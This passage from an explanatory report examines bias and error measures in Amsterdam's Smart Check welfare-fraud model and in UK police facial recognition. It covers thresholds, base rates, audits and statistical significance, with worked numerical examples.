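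Smart Check also failed as a screening tool. It increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to warrant one than those caseworkers flagged.

Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human was to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the caseworkers' results came from earlier applicants, and differences between the two groups could have affected any comparison.

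### Why the gaps changed direction

In the test, the corrected model had roughly equal results by nationality but was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women. If the city made no further changes before the pilot, the reversal must have come from the applicants, how staff judged the flags, or chance.

The applicants in the pilot probably differed from those in the test data. The test applications dated from the COVID-19 pandemic, while the city ran the pilot in the summer of 2023. People who lost work during the pandemic may have had different incomes, assets and housing from later applicants. Weerts adds that a change in law or policy can make past decisions a poor guide to new ones.

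The training data also differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because they came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. Under the manual process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the city's benefit population. A caseworker's flag could be wrong, so the two figures measure different things, but they suggest that faulty applications were much rarer among ordinary applications than in the training data.

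Suppose half the training cases and 7 percent of new applications are faulty, and that faulty applications look the same as they did in training, as do sound ones. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Before considering any features, the odds of a fault were 1 in training and are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, among new applications. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of 0.096, so the city would be investigating people whose applications have only about a 9 percent chance of being faulty.

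The same change makes far more flags wrong, even if the model's error rates stay constant. Take a model that catches half of the faulty applications and flags 30 percent of the sound ones:

| Applications per 1,000 | Half are faulty | 7% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 250 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| False discovery rate | 37.5% | 89% |

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed the excessive flagging. A higher threshold would reduce the number of investigations but might not close the gaps between groups.

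A lower base rate alone also doesn't explain why Dutch applicants became worse off. In the earlier example with equal false positive shares, the false positive rates were 26 percent for Dutch and 35 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rate fell to 7 percent in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 25 percent of all Dutch applicants and 33 percent of all non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants, so something besides the base rate probably changed.

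Subjective labels could also have affected the result. Suppose staff review 100 flagged applications from each group, and 40 in each are sound. If prejudice leads staff to find fault with 10 of the sound non-Dutch applications but none of the sound Dutch ones, they will record 40 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 30 for non-Dutch applicants, and the model will appear biased against Dutch applicants. But staff also judged the flags in the earlier test, so this explains the reversal only if their standards changed or different people reviewed the applications.

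The pilot was also small enough that chance could explain the gap. Suppose it included 800 men and 800 women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. The z-value for that difference is about 1.4, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, z would be about 2.1, just above the threshold. Lighthouse Reports' article gives no significance test for this gap.

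The low threshold is the best-supported explanation for the extra investigations. No one has established why the gaps reversed. A longer pilot could have shown whether the reversal persisted, and checking a random sample of unflagged applications would have shown what the model missed. Weerts reports that Dutch public bodies increasingly collect such samples, although some inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

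### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

After reweighing, the gap in false positives shrank and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. The impossibility theorems do not support such a strong claim, because they rule out only exact equality and allow several gaps to shrink together.

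The original model's own figures can show how. Suppose a better model flagged another 100 out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and was right about 75 of them, with no change for non-Dutch applicants. The gaps between the groups would change as follows:

| Measure | Original gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Share wrongly flagged | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
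| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.3 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 3.0 points |

All four gaps shrink because the new flags on Dutch applicants are more accurate than the old ones, which were right only 60 percent of the time. The extra flags would find 75 more faulty applications, but they would also wrongly flag 25 more Dutch people without saving anyone else from a wrong flag, so the change would not necessarily be an improvement for applicants.

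Reweighing added no new information about applicants, which left less room to improve several measures at once. The trade-off in Amsterdam resulted from this particular model and correction. The harm to parents was not inevitable either, since the city could have included parenthood in its bias tests and looked for a version that narrowed both gaps.

Weerts objects more broadly that methods aimed directly at equal numbers usually ignore what caused the gap. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals at Dutch public and semi-public organisations, and none reported using these methods. They preferred to find and address the cause, for example by collecting better data or dropping features with no convincing connection to the decision.

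### An audit that the city ran for the journalists

Lighthouse Reports requested the city's records in January 2023 and received the model's code and documentation. European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests for the city to run on its own computers, and the city returned only the totals.

These were confusion matrices for the training and test data, the trial without consequences, and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighing. The city divided applicants in eight ways: by sex, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, three age limits, full-time parenthood, and part-time parenthood. From these counts, the journalists could calculate every common error measure and find the gap for parents without seeing anyone's file.

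The arrangement depended on trust, because the city could have supplied false numbers. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. If some of the new test cases had been used in training, the model would look more accurate than it was. Some results for the reweighed model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were similar.

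Totals also limit what an auditor can investigate. The journalists could not test de Zwart's main concern, because separate tables for women and for non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women. They also could not reread files to check whether staff had labelled them fairly. In Rotterdam, by contrast, journalists had been able to test a welfare model on residents' anonymised data, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe.

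A third party could instead combine the algorithm's results with the sensitive data. Weerts describes the Selectiviteitsscan, a tool from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis that lets public bodies test their algorithms this way without seeing the sensitive data. This would reduce the need to trust the owner's calculations, but the third party would still depend on the owner's records of who was flagged and why.

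### Caseworkers' bias and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city needed this comparison to know whether a gap in the model's results was larger or smaller than the gap in its caseworkers' decisions.

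Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping meant choosing to return to a biased manual process. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

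The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. The city first presented its plans to the council in autumn 2021 and responded to its criticism by using fewer variables and excluding age. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", which describes its influence on the variables better than its advice to stop the experiment.

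The council objected to the model whether or not it was less fair than caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the manual process discriminated too. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but none of them represented the people Smart Check would screen. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that risk profiling threatens the presumption of innocence and that secrecy leaves people unable to challenge it. Amsterdam's openness partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not the objection to profiling itself.

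The city still uses algorithms. In October 2023 it told its audit office that giving them up altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025 it has used one to identify qualifying requests for tax relief (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

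## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software they used to match faces with custody photographs produced more false matches for women, Black people and younger people. They raised the software's threshold for a match, which reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

### Early audits of face software

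*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited face software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on a fixed set of photographs. The products had to classify 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries as male or female. They misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

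In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of these women and Kairos 22.5 percent; the first audit had not covered either company. Publicity probably pushed the named companies to improve, although they could also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the test.

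Those products guessed a person's sex, whereas police software tries to identify the person in a picture. Its most serious error is to suggest the wrong person.

### The test of the police algorithm

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. An algorithm made by Cognitec scores how closely the custody images resemble the probe image, and the officer receives a list of the best matches above a threshold.

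The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this algorithm for the Home Office and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The probe images showed 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. These images included custody-style portraits, selfies and pictures taken indoors and outdoors. The gallery, the set of images to search, contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

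The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these that returned the right person. It ran another 3,914 searches in which the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any result was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these that returned at least one person above the threshold.

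With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the person is not in the gallery. The table shows the effect of different thresholds:

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White women | False positive rate, Black women |
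|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so the average for all Black volunteers greatly understates the rate for Black women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 percent) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1 percent).

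The hundredfold ratio is imprecise because White volunteers had so few false matches. Their rate of 0.04 percent had a standard error of 0.04 points, which suggests that a single volunteer accounted for all of them. The difference between White volunteers and the other two groups is still far too large to be due to chance. The ratio is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. At a match threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to about 5, but the gap between the false match rates of Black and White women widens from 10 to 57 percentage points.

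A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match but created a different disparity. The software found the right person in 97.9 percent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent for White volunteers and 86.9 percent for Black volunteers, including 83.0 percent for Black men. A missed match may spare a suspect, but it can also leave a victim's case unsolved. At 0.85, false matches were rare on these photographs, and the software found the right person at almost identical rates for Black and White volunteers, 96.8 and 96.9 percent.

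### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The police database is about 106 times the size of the laboratory's gallery, and a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. If every extra image had the same small, independent chance of causing a false match, a false positive rate of f in the test would become:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Here k is how many times larger the new gallery is. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate would rise from 2.7 percent to about 94 percent. This estimate is too high because some people's faces produce many false matches and others produce none, and several custody images may show the same person. But it shows why a low error rate in the test does not guarantee a low one in use.

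The make-up of the gallery also matters, since most false matches are to someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the probe image. Black women made up a sixth of the laboratory's gallery but only about 1 percent of the arrests it cites for the six groups. If the police database has the same make-up as those arrests, it holds about 6.4 times as many images of Black women as the test gallery and 84 times as many of White women. Applying the formula within each group gives false positive rates, at a threshold of 0.80, of roughly 49 percent for Black women and 8 percent for White women. These figures are rough, and the laboratory published no estimate for a gallery of this size. They suggest that in police use the ratio between the two groups' rates could be much smaller than 100, while false matches could be far more common than in the test.

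A false match harms the person whose custody photograph appears in the results, because police may treat that person as a suspect. Who is at risk depends partly on who appears in the probe images. The laboratory calculated who would make up the false matches if the probe images had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 percent of the top false matches, about nine times their share of arrests, while White men would make up 29 percent, less than half their share. The calculation still used the balanced gallery, so the shares would differ in searches of the real database.

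The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias. Police decisions about whom to search for can therefore produce a disparity even with perfect software. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that in South Wales, ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of those officers selected for face checks in 2025, but about 7 percent of the population.

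### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The public learned of the laboratory's findings in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to describe what happened in between. The council had ordered a higher threshold, which, according to the documents, significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the month after making it.

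Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He added that a longer list of suspects is not necessarily better, because false matches waste police time.

The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true positive rate from 99.0 to 91.9 percent. If every possible match at the lower setting had been correct, and police images had behaved like the laboratory's, the share of searches with a result would have fallen from 56 to about 52 percent. The actual drop was much larger. Most of the lost results may have been wrong, or blurred faces and bad angles may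 make police images so much worse than the laboratory's that the right person often scores below the higher threshold.

To tell these explanations apart, police would need to record how many results investigators confirmed at each threshold, because the reported figures count only possible matches. As a rough comparison, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland obtained positive matches in 81 of 4,006 searches (2.02 percent) across the national database and a database of child abuse images. If confirmed matches are as rare elsewhere, most of the results that forces lost were probably useless. But Scottish cases may differ, and even a few lost matches could include serious offenders.

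The council might have found a compromise that preserved more leads by testing several thresholds on old cases with known outcomes, or by using a stricter setting for minor crimes than for murders. A separate threshold for each ethnic group would have required police to guess the ethnicity of a stranger in a poor image.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, but the Home Office has said that at the operational setting the algorithm finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. Later figures also suggest that the stricter setting was not restored. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the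 year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match.

Other regulators could not challenge the reversal because they did not know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" to have only just been told. The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout.

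### The replacement algorithm

As a longer-term solution, the Home Office bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results for the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. Idemia uses a different scoring scale from Cognitec, so their thresholds cannot be compared directly. Correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the highest false match scored 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981, such as 3,500, found the right person every time and returned nobody else, so error rates did not differ between groups.

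Using more accurate software is a better correction than moving Cognitec's threshold, because it reduces both false matches and missed ones. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, since they make an exception for perfect prediction. But the result applies to clear photographs and a gallery of 180,000 images. In a gallery of 19 million, the best-scoring lookalike would probably score higher than 3,051. A blurred probe image could lower the right person's score below 3,981. Either change would narrow the gap between the scores of correct and false matches. If the scores overlapped, police would again have to choose between more false matches and more missed ones.

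Results differed between groups when the laboratory moved the threshold outside the perfect range. At a threshold of 7,727, where the algorithm missed 5 percent of correct matches overall, it found 95.3 percent of Black men but only 90.2 percent of Black women. The evaluation therefore supports the Home Office's claim that the algorithm can run without significant group differences, provided police choose a suitable threshold and keep to it.

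In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test Idemia's algorithm in operational use early in 2026, but it is unclear whether Idemia's algorithm has since replaced Cognitec's. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but Bot Mutiny's account of their findings does not identify the algorithm. No one has yet published a before-and-after comparison of the two algorithms on real police searches.

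### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no difference

The Idemia test also shows how a small study can miss a gap between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, chosen to produce false matches in 5 percent of searches, the false match rates were 3.5 percent for White volunteers, 6.3 percent for Asian volunteers and 6.6 percent for Black volunteers. The p-value was 0.088, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the laboratory did not count the variation as statistically significant.

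The Black rate was still 3.1 points higher than the White rate in this sample. Its standard error was 1.4 points and the White rate's was 0.9, which gives a standard error for the difference of:

√(1.4² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.7 points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −0.2 to 6.4 points. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a rate for Black people well over twice the rate for White people. Reporting only that the difference was "not significant" would hide the second possibility.

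Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If the true gap were 3.1 points, a study this precise would find it significant slightly less than half the time. To raise the power to 80 percent, the laboratory would have needed more than twice as many volunteers, about 250 Black and 380 White people instead of 111 and 168. Taking more photographs of the same people would help less, because some faces repeatedly produce false matches.

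The choice of statistical test can also affect whether a gap counts as significant. When the laboratory examined Cognitec's algorithm, it compared Black women directly with Black men. In the Idemia results at 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.6 percent for Black men, a significant difference under the same direct comparison (z of about 2.2). But the laboratory instead tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and obtained a p-value of 0.068. Testing the groups together guards against picking out a gap that arose by chance, but it can miss a real gap between two of them.

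None of the 60 Black women in the test had a false match at 3,500, but 60 people are too few to rule out a problem that affects one woman in 30. Even if 5 percent of all Black women had faces that produced a false match, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

The laboratory considers a system fair, or "equitable", if results do not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. Under the second condition, a system is more likely to pass if fewer people take part in the test. A sounder rule would set the largest acceptable gap between groups in advance and require the gap's whole confidence interval to fall below it.

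Essex Police used software from the company Corsight for live facial recognition, which scans people in public and compares them with a watchlist. Two studies of the software disagreed about whether a difference between groups was statistically significant. Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* reports that the force had commissioned academics at the University of Cambridge and paused its use of the technology over concerns about bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had also identified possible risks to accuracy.

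Two studies can disagree in this way without either being wrong. Suppose both find that a system recognises 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. The difference is just statistically significant in a study with 200 people in each group (z is about 2.0), but not in one with 100 in each (z is 1.4). Together, the studies provide stronger evidence of a gap than either does alone. A force that treated the second result as clearing the software would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence of equality. Essex's decision to pause was therefore reasonable, even though the evidence did not settle the question.

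Very low error counts also make it hard to test for bias. Police Professional describes a live trial in Croydon in which cameras captured about 470,000 faces and the Metropolitan Police recorded only one false alert. This is good evidence that false alerts were rare, but one is too few to show whether the system treats ethnic groups equally.

### Officers as a safeguard

The Home Office's main defence of the existing system is that people check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Police must treat a match as intelligence (a lead to investigate), not as evidence of identity. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how forces used the technology.

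The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, found that these checks were unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Users also submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes a reliable match less likely. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of the reason.

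Careful checking by officers would prevent many mistakes, but it would not necessarily remove the difference between groups. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for White women, none of whom are in the database, and the software returns false matches in 99 and 1 of them respectively. If officers correctly reject 90 percent of the false matches in each group, about 10 searches for Black women and 0.1 for White women would still lead police to the wrong person, so the error rate for Black women would remain 99 times as high. The software also selects the people who look most like the suspect, so the false matches officers see are often the hardest to reject.

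The laboratory did not test officers' decisions, and the published findings do not include the share of false matches that officers reject in each group. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. But nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match, and incomplete records make such cases harder to find. Forces could test officers' review of matches by adding known false matches to their work and comparing how often officers accept them for each group. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using images of weapons.

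Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found police forces complied less well with data-protection rules in retrospective searches than in live use. The regulator asked for better training, senior oversight and record keeping, and for checks on accuracy and bias.

The inspectorate also warned that the UK had no comprehensive law on police facial recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published by the Home Office a week before the inspectorate's report, promised new legislation and an independent watchdog. A watchdog with access to the threshold, search results and officers' decisions could check whether a future change of settings reduced false matches without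 unacceptable drawbacks. The police did not establish this in 2024 before reversing an earlier change.
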